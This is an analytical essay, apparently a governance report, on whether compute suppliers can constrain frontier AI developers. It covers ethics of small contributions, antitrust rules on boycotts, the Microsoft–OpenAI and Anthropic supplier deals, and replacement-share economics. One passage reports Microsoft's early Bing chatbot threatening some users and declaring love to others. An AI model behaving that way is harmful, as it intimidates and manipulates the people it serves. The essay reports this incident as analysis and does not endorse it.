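If small contributions can help, people may have a duty to make them. Nefsky thinks this duty applies to their choices over time. Someone concerned about the climate should forgo enough car journeys, but no particular journey has to be wrong. A supplier could similarly have a duty to turn away a reasonable number of doubtful customers without having to refuse every one.

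People face the same question when a chip or cloud company offers them a job. Glover discussed a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but who knows that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. The difference an engineer makes by accepting is her work minus the work of whoever the company would have hired instead. If there are many equally good applicants, that difference may be close to nothing, and she might do more good with the salary or by arguing for better safeguards from inside. Her refusal could matter more if there are few, because the post might stay empty for months, or the company might fill it from a competitor, which would then have a vacancy. Glover thought that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but that people overlook many of the differences their acts make.

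### Three ways in which effects could accumulate

"Small contributions add up" can mean that one supplier's effects accumulate over thousands of customers and many years. This can happen only if other suppliers would not fully replace what it provides. If a cloud company rents 100 kilowatts to each of 2,000 customers, it supplies 200 megawatts in total. If others would replace 95% of that, the company adds only 10 megawatts that its customers would not otherwise have had. The effects also must not cancel out. Some customers will make AI safer and others more dangerous, so the sum could be close to zero even with thousands of them. A rule that the supplier applies to every customer, such as an identity check, is more likely to have effects that accumulate.

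Small contributions add up less over time than they seem to. If the world's compute triples every year, a fixed amount of compute falls to 1/243 of its original share within five years. A supplier's yearly effects add up to something important only if the supplier grows with the market or its early effects last, for example because a safeguard becomes a permanent part of how developers work.

People may instead mean that many suppliers together have a large effect. This is obviously true if the group includes everyone. For a smaller group, it depends on whether the group is large enough to overcome the slack. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffers that Budolfson describes, and argues that the best reasons for one person not to bother usually apply to the group too. If the slack is 60 megawatts and all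 the willing suppliers together control five megawatts, their joint refusal will probably fail too. If they control 90, they could succeed, but only while companies outside the group can't expand to fill the gap.

Finally, one supplier's rules might change what other suppliers treat as normal. The supplier's size may hardly matter for this effect. For this to happen, other companies have to notice the rule, adopt it when they would not have done so without the first supplier's example, and keep it when it costs them money. Kagan leaves such effects out of his calculation but says they are often significant and may be decisive.

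Glover called one version of this a spiral. A political party that loses votes looks less worth voting for and loses more, so a single vote can matter even when the party has no chance of winning. Among suppliers, each company that adopts a rule leaves refused customers with fewer alternatives, which makes the rule more effective for the next company. But a company's example can also be misused, as when authoritarian governments cited Cloudflare's removals in their own demands. Rivals may also respond to a strict supplier by advertising their lack of restrictions.

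### Why refusing together could work

Suppose a developer needs 100 megawatts, and six cloud companies each have 30 to spare. If one company refuses to supply the developer, 150 megawatts are still available, and if two refuse, 120 are. A third refusal leaves the developer 10 megawatts short, and each further refusal widens the shortfall by 30. Each company would be right to think that refusing alone would achieve nothing, even though the six could stop the project by refusing together.

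In 1984 Parfit thought that cases like this called for an extra moral principle. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither person makes a difference. Parfit held that each still acts wrongly because together they cause harm. He withdrew the argument in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now thought that a group may do worse than it could have done even if each member does the best thing available given what the others do, and that each member should predict how the others will act and then choose the act with the best expected result.

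The draft also distinguishes two kinds of trap, using a map on which higher ground is better. In the first, people are on flat ground in a valley, where one person's move changes nothing. In the second, they are on a low peak, where one person moving alone makes things worse, although everyone could reach a higher peak by moving together. Compute suppliers can face either trap. If one supplier refuses a customer and an equally careful rival accepts them, the refusal usually changes nothing. If the customer instead goes to a company that never checks what its machines are running, the refusal may do harm.

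An agreement can get suppliers out of either trap by changing what each can expect of the others. Parfit describes a conditional promise, in which each person promises to act only if everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody risks acting alone, and each knows that the deal will fail without them. He thought unanimity would be hard to reach in large groups. A few chip designers might manage it, but dozens of neoclouds probably couldn't. Even a small group would struggle to keep the agreement, because a developer that several suppliers have refused will pay the remaining ones more.

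### What competition law allows

Promises of this kind also carry legal risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to turn away a customer, known as a group boycott, can break that rule even if each could lawfully refuse alone. A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, although the law restricts monopolists more tightly.

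Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing designers that had agreed not to supply shops selling copies of their designs. It held that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Compute suppliers who agreed to boycott a reckless developer would be relying on a similar argument about public safety.

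Before condemning a boycott, courts often consider whether the group has market power and whether its agreement has some benefit for competition. But suppliers need market power to stop a developer, so the boycotts most likely to work are also the most exposed to legal challenge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would face further suspicion if they jointly refused Anthropic, because all three compete with it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows exceptions, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains.

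Suppliers have legally safer ways to coordinate. American law generally protects companies that lobby together for a new rule. Once a government has banned a type of sale, suppliers can all refuse it without any agreement. One supplier can also publish its conditions and leave others to decide separately whether to copy them. Matching policies are not illegal in themselves, but if executives met beforehand to choose which developers to refuse, a court could treat the matching refusals as evidence of a boycott.

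## The view that a few suppliers hold power over AI developers

The third view is that a few suppliers have leverage over developers because few companies can supply compute on the scale that frontier developers need, even if no single supplier changes much in the long run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in developers, sell developers' models to cloud customers and build competing models. A developer that falls out with one of them over chips could therefore lose investment and customers as well.

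### Where the power comes from

Equity is the most familiar source of this power. A shareholder may have votes, a board seat or the right to veto a restructuring. But some shares carry no votes, so a large stake doesn't prove control. An investor that pays in instalments can also gain power by making each payment depend on the developer meeting a target.

In an exclusivity agreement, a developer promises to buy from only one supplier. A right of first refusal is a weaker version, which requires the developer to offer new business to that supplier before going elsewhere. Young developers accept such terms because they need the money, but the terms stop them from finding alternatives that would have strengthened their position later.

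A supplier may also have a licence to run the developer's models in its own products. It then has less to lose from a dispute with the developer, because it keeps the models for as long as the licence lasts. It can also decide when a product built on them is ready for the public.

When a cloud company sells a developer's model through its marketplace, it bills the customers and keeps a fee. It could promote its own model to the same customers instead. It also sees what they pay, which helps it set the price of a competing model and judge how much more the developer could afford to pay for compute.

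The last source of suppliers' power is scarce capacity. In a shortage, a supplier can serve other customers first or raise its price without needing a special right in a contract. This power extends up the supply chain to Nvidia, which reportedly approves the end customers of some clouds that buy its chips.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has used nearly all of these with OpenAI. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It could insist that OpenAI use its cloud, Azure, but it had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In 2020 it also obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Other companies could send requests to GPT-3, but only Microsoft got access to the model itself.

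Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023, when it reportedly committed another $10 billion. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's research, products and API, and Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own software. Microsoft's licence didn't cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so the board could in principle cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models.

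On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did and had no vote to block it. Within three days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to join them unless the board resigned, saying that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

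The threat was credible partly because Microsoft had chips for the new group to use and a licence to OpenAI's existing models. Microsoft couldn't veto Altman's dismissal, but it could help make the decision ruinous for OpenAI. Microsoft wasn't the only cause, though, since many employees were loyal to Altman and many stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares collapsed. Afterwards Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

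By then OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025, the companies replaced Azure's exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other clouds, but only for capacity that Microsoft chose not to supply. Microsoft had a second source of leverage that year, because OpenAI needed its consent to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. Some of OpenAI's funding depended on this change, and the negotiations took months.

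In the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft got about 27% of the restructured OpenAI and rights to its models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, so the board could no longer decide that alone. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over compute. It could still stop OpenAI from selling API access through other clouds, except to American national security customers.

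Microsoft gave up most of that power too in April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and the total revenue that OpenAI must share is capped. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, and OpenAI must still usually release new products on Azure first.

Microsoft's power to block OpenAI shrank as OpenAI found other suppliers and investors. People who think suppliers have little effect on AI development would expect this. But the shift took more than six years, and Microsoft got a large and lasting financial interest in exchange for some of what it gave up.

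### Anthropic's suppliers, investors and rivals

Anthropic has never depended on a single cloud the way OpenAI did. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs while still calling Amazon its "primary training partner", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025). By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. A year later Google's total was about $23 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* puts Amazon's total at $13 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts it at about $18 billion.

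These investments give the investors very little formal control. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting Class N shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, Mint reports. Agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each company can waive its own limit.

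The conditions on future funding may matter more. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches specified levels of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Both arrangements reward Anthropic for growing, so they could make a slowdown more expensive. They probably put little pressure on Anthropic at present, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and then raised about $79 billion more in its share sale.

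Sales give providers more influence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% from cloud partners in 2023. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, including these three, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's products they sold, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Selling through partners can also affect safety. Anthropic told investors that its checks on customers vary by sales channel, which could make malicious users harder to keep out, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

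Anthropic describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute. In a confidential draft that Reuters saw, it added that what they learn about its prices could influence how much compute they allocate to it. The warnings show that Anthropic's suppliers have the means and a motive to act against it, but companies list possible risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't evidence that any supplier has done so.

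The contracts would make it expensive for Anthropic to leave its suppliers. In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amendment also listed higher minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft than the October filing had, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Press reports before the public filing gave lower totals, such as the $518 billion in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, because they relied on the draft.

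| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | What Anthropic owes if it needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | The difference between its spending and the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | The difference between its spending and the minimum |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | 2033 | The minimum, whether or not it uses the capacity |
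| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Nothing further once it has cancelled with 90 days' notice, possible from early 2027 |

Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaks it, and the draft described a similar condition for Microsoft. Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs. Anthropic says that moving work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient, even though its software already runs on four kinds of chip.

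Scarcity has also raised costs, because a developer that runs short of compute has to pay what the remaining sellers ask. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than similar compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

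### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX, the rocket company, became a large compute supplier after taking over xAI, whose Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

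The deal soon grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the terms in SpaceX's June share prospectus with those Anthropic filed in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion at the full rate | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029 |
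| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The larger payment presumably buys more capacity, so the price per chip may not be higher. The total is a maximum that assumes neither side leaves early. If one side gave notice as soon as it could, the two agreements would end between April and June 2027.

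Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short notice period, and the company's lawyers later cited it to the SEC. The regulator had asked why SpaceX hadn't filed the contracts, since American companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied on 1 June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or that it could use the capacity for its own models. It added that its business could not substantially depend on a contract that either side could end on 90 days' notice.

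SpaceX had a legal reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that much of that money went to SpaceX, though neither company has said so. The claim about redeployment is still plausible because other developers would probably take the chips during a shortage, but SpaceX might have to lower its price if the shortage eased.

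Anthropic would have more trouble adjusting. At full delivery it would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the roughly $9.8 billion it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute is probably much smaller than its share of the bill, because short-term contracts cost more. If SpaceX supplied a fifth of the compute and Anthropic replaced none of it, the earlier formula gives a delay of 2.4 months, assuming compute triples yearly. The delay would be longer if the loss interrupted a major training run. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, point out that SpaceX could leave before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives.

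When the deal became public in May, Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Neither company has confirmed that the contracts contain such a term. In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts said that the deal would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

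After the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice without proving harm, so it will hardly need the right that Musk claimed. That right would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act before the initial periods end or cut Anthropic off immediately.

### Dependence in both directions

Suppliers also need their largest customers. Amazon built its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, and it collects fees when its customers buy Claude. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the price set for the public sale in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Either could hurt Anthropic by withholding compute, but it would lose part of its investment and send a customer to its competitors. Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC also bought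 or agreed to buy shares alongside the public sale, so they have some of the same reason not to hurt Anthropic.

Take-or-pay commitments also tie the companies together. Anthropic must keep paying even if its sales fall, which makes it easier for a supplier to justify building more capacity, but the supplier then depends on Anthropic being able to pay. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are about 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though some payments run until 2045. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the International Monetary Fund's worry that disappointing AI profits could cause a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

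Cape Fear Advisors counted $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments in the 2 November amendment as conditional or open to termination. For example, either side can end a $34.9 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda because Lambda didn't secure a building lease in time, though Anthropic has said it doesn't currently intend to end it. Even when a take-or-pay contract gives the supplier reliable income, the developer has reliable compute only if the supplier can deliver on time.

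Mutual dependence makes threats less likely, but the side that could replace the other more quickly still has more power. In a shortage, a cloud company can rent the same chips to another developer within weeks or months, while the developer it dropped may not find another supplier. If there were too many data centres, the cloud company would have idle machines and the developer could demand a lower price. A long contract reduces both sides' power to make threats until it ends. The SpaceX agreement does this only until early 2027, so it is a better example of supplier power than the much longer Amazon contract.

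### Competition inquiries and rules on switching

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on internal documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion. In return, they had received various combinations of equity, revenue shares, exclusivity, consultation rights and some control rights. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

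The staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it more expensive for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that competitors lacked, including details of the developers' finances. The study is good evidence that most of the sources of power described above appeared in real contracts. However, it did not find that any company had broken the law, and it predates the much larger deals of 2026.

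After a court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US Department of Justice proposed in 2024 making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would hurt it and reduce competition in AI. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The FTC also reportedly opened an investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses.

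In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships under merger law but did not open a full investigation into any of them. It decided in September 2024 that the Amazon–Anthropic deal fell outside its jurisdiction, partly because Anthropic's British turnover was too small. Two months later it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect Anthropic's commercial policy.

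In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but that this had not become control. One reason was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute after their contract changed that January. The CMA, which had evidence from both companies, therefore thought that access to other clouds reduced a supplier's influence over a frontier developer.

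The European Commission decided in 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's investment as a merger, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. It has since concentrated on the cloud market, and in November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the EU's stricter rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. The CMA had expressed similar concerns in July 2025, when it found that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switched provider each year.

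The EU's Data Act, which has mostly applied since September 2025, is meant to make switching cloud providers easier. Cloud customers in the EU can generally leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally help them move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch, though they can still charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. An AI developer that switches would still have to find enough chips elsewhere and adapt its software if the new hardware is different. The law should therefore help an ordinary business move its data much more than it would help Anthropic replace Amazon.

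### Whether a supplier has changed a safety decision

There is no publicly known case of a compute supplier making a frontier developer change a safety decision by threatening to withhold compute, or forcing a developer to end a pause early. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed its 2026 pauses to a supplier, although private pressure could have gone unreported.

Microsoft has come closest to holding such power over a developer, through its rights to OpenAI's models. In late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India through Bing, its search engine, without first getting the required approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in them but later confirmed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft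 not to release its new Bing chatbot too quickly. After Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, it threatened some users and declared love to others.

In both cases the supplier weakened safety precautions without having to persuade OpenAI, because it could release the model in its own product. An independent company renting out chips couldn't have done this. The cases are evidence of what happens when a developer trades rights to its models for compute and money, but not of what a supplier could achieve by threatening to cut off compute.

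Microsoft's part in reversing Altman's dismissal is better evidence of influence over who governs a developer than of influence over a particular safety decision. Microsoft's offer of jobs helped to remove directors whose role was to put OpenAI's mission before its profits, and their removal may have affected later safety decisions. But Emmett Shear, interim chief executive during the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

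On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making that promise, and no supplier is known to have tested it. Musk's claim about harm to humanity is the most explicit attempt by a supplier to make compute depend on how a developer's AI behaves, but there is no sign that Anthropic has changed a model or a release because of it.

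## When a provider refuses, does the work stop or move elsewhere?

If a supplier cut off a developer over how its AI behaves, the developer would immediately start looking for another supplier. It might find one within weeks or have to abandon a training run. The outcome depends on what the refusing supplier does with its machines and whether other suppliers refuse too.

### Three kinds of refusal

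A provider can turn one customer away and rent the same capacity to another, as SpaceX told regulators it could do with Anthropic's. This changes who gets compute but not the total amount, though it can still matter a lot to the people involved. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher, and later cut the compute for one of his teams in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

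A provider can also decide not to build new capacity, for example by cancelling a planned data centre. The world then has less compute unless other suppliers build more than they otherwise would have.

Several suppliers can also refuse the same customer. If only one refuses, the customer orders from another and total demand doesn't change. The order disappears if every capable supplier refuses, and suppliers with spare machines then have less reason to build more. In a shortage, though, other customers will probably take the capacity, so total compute may barely fall even if the refused developer gets none. Suppliers could reduce total compute more directly by agreeing to build less, but that would raise the same ethical and legal problems as other joint action.

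### How much other suppliers build instead

Economists can estimate the replacement share for unbuilt capacity from two numbers. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which suppliers expand when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which purchases change after the same price rise. It is negative because buyers cut back, so the formula uses its absolute value, |ε|.

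Suppose the market has Q megawatts of compute and one supplier leaves W megawatts unbuilt. Buyers compete for what remains, and the price rises by x per cent. Other suppliers add η × x% × Q, while buyers give up |ε| × x% × Q. The price stops rising when these two amounts cover the missing capacity:

(η + |ε|) × x% × Q = W

The part that other suppliers cover is the replacement share:

r = η / (η + |ε|)

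The table applies this to a 10,000-megawatt market in which one supplier leaves 100 megawatts unbuilt. The elasticities are illustrative, not estimates for compute.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity (size) | Price rise | Others build | Buyers give up | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 29 MW | 71 MW | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3% | 67 MW | 33 MW | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3% | 67 MW | 33 MW | 67% |

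With elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5, neither suppliers nor buyers can adjust much, which is plausible over a few months. Elasticities of 2 and 1 are more like a market over several years, when companies have time to build factories and power stations. In the last row, suppliers are just as slow to expand as in the first, but they replace 67 megawatts instead of 29 because buyers are even less flexible and will pay prices high enough to bring in more supply. A shortage therefore doesn't by itself make withholding compute effective.

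The method comes from debates over oil, where opponents of drilling limits often say that another country will pump whatever one country leaves in the ground. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) applied it to a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands and found that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels and displace about 0.4 barrels from elsewhere. In later work on American federal land, Erickson and Lazarus found that each barrel left undeveloped would cut consumption by about half a barrel, as Erickson explained in DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels on US Public* (2018).

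In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in general form and reject the claim that other suppliers replace every withheld barrel. Full replacement would require buyers to ignore price completely or other suppliers to expand without any rise in price. The researchers ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and types of oil, and withholding oil reduced emissions in nearly 99% of them. This result is only as reliable as the input ranges, though. Nobody can observe which well replaces a particular withheld barrel, or what replaces a withheld megawatt.

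The results can also depend heavily on the assumptions. *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, where Erickson and Lazarus worked, gives a saving of as little as 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 if countries do little else about climate change, compared with about 280 million tonnes in Erickson and Lazarus's main estimate. *New Keystone XL Paper Probably Wrong*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that the pipeline study used the wrong point on the supply curve for the oil prices at which blocking the pipeline would matter. An elasticity from one set of market conditions may be badly wrong in another. For compute, figures from early 2025, when cloud companies had chips to spare, would be a poor guide to 2026.

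A refusal also matters only if the supplier would otherwise have built the capacity. Michael Lazarus admitted in an interview (Davis 2014, *Q&A*) that it was "a speculative question" whether the pipeline would increase oil production at all. If a cloud company says it has cancelled a data centre for ethical reasons, but it could never have got the power connection, the cancellation changes nothing.

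The effect of withholding also depends on who replaces the provider. Prest and colleagues multiply the replacement oil by its own emissions, because dirtier oil can undo some of the benefit. The same calculation works for compute. If a fraction r of the withheld megawatts is replaced, and each replacement does h times as much harm as the megawatt withheld, then withholding reduces harm only if r × h is less than 1. With 29% replaced, the replacements would have to be 3.5 times as harmful to cancel the benefit, but with 67% replaced, 1.5 times would be enough. A careful provider that stops building could therefore increase harm if careless ones take over most of its business. Hindustan Times reports that desperate startups are signing with companies that lack proper security, which is some reason to worry about this.

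### What the shortage of 2026 does to the estimate

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the replacement share for AI compute. The closest evidence on demand is in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies how customers buy access to language models. Its preliminary short-run elasticities are just above one in size. If demand for chips were about as flexible, a supply elasticity of 0.2 would give a replacement share of about 17%. But buying access to a model differs from renting chips, since a customer can switch to a cheaper model without needing proportionally fewer chips.

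By contrast, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange GPU rentals, says in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that demand is "relatively inelastic (for now)" because companies get back several times what they spend on AI tools. With a demand elasticity of 0.1, the replacement share would be 67%, as in the last row of the table. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

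The evidence that compute is scarce is much better. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 market participants. Later in 2026, Hindustan Times, also relying on SemiAnalysis, reported a 60% increase over twelve months. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and before late 2025 most people in the market expected its rental price to fall as newer chips arrived.

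IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found that published prices rose too. Amazon's rate for reserving an H100 through its prepaid Capacity Blocks went from $5.19 an hour in August 2026 to $5.97 in October. Capacity Blocks and one-year contracts are different products, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but both rose.

Prices don't reflect the full shortage, because many buyers couldn't get chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They call the comparison difficult,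 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

High prices haven't quickly produced more supply. In January 2026, rising memory costs pushed up server prices so much that some data-centre owners delayed or abandoned projects, SemiAnalysis reports. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in AI chips, will probably remain in short supply for at least three years, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. This suggests that short-run supply elasticity is low, but we can't estimate it from the price data because demand was rising at the same time.

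The formula also assumes that prices rise until supply and demand match, but compute providers often ration their machines instead. Companies that rent GPUs on demand usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally. If one of them withdraws capacity while the rest are full, the next customer to ask goes without. That customer might be a startup with ten employees or a safety research group, and we can't predict which from the elasticities.

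Long contracts are another problem for the formula. A developer that signed for five years pays the agreed price, so a rise in the market price gives it no reason to use less. If only a fifth of the market is open to new prices and buyers in that fifth have a demand elasticity of 0.5, the elasticity for the whole market is 0.1. The replacement share then rises from 29% to 67%, assuming suppliers respond as before. But they may respond less, because they have also promised their new capacity to other customers, and that would lower the share again. The formula is useful for showing how much each assumption matters, but it can't give a reliable figure for a particular refusal in 2026.

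The most important difference from oil may be that chips stay on the market when a data centre goes unbuilt. If a cloud company cancels its order, Nvidia can sell the chips to another company with a building and power ready. Other companies could replace nearly all the unbuilt capacity if chips are the scarcest input, but much less if power is, because the chips might sit in a warehouse. A memory manufacturer that declined to expand could reduce total compute far more, because fewer chips would be made. The suppliers that can reduce the world's compute are therefore mostly further up the supply chain than the cloud companies that deal with developers.

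### What it costs a customer to move

Even a customer that finds another supplier has to get its software running there. If the new supplier has the same chips, engineers still have to reconnect storage, networking, security and the program that assigns jobs to machines. Moving to a different kind of chip is harder, because developers may have to rewrite their kernels, the small programs that get the most speed out of a particular chip. They may also have to check that the model still trains properly, since chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences can build up over a long run. Anthropic has already done much of this work by making its software run on several kinds of chip, but a smaller company that only uses Nvidia's probably hasn't.

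Moving data to a new provider is usually less of an obstacle than people expect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than three minutes. A 10-petabyte training collection would take about nine days at the same speed. If the old provider charged five cents per gigabyte, moving the collection would cost $500,000, a very small expense for a frontier developer but one that might matter to a startup.

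The wait for chips is likely to be a bigger problem. A customer looking for chips in March 2026 might have had to wait five months or longer for newly built capacity, unless it found a tenant willing to sublet. Cloud companies used to rent out clusters without long commitments, but they now want multiyear contracts and often as much as 30% of the cost upfront, Hindustan Times reports. Some also ask startups for a guarantor.

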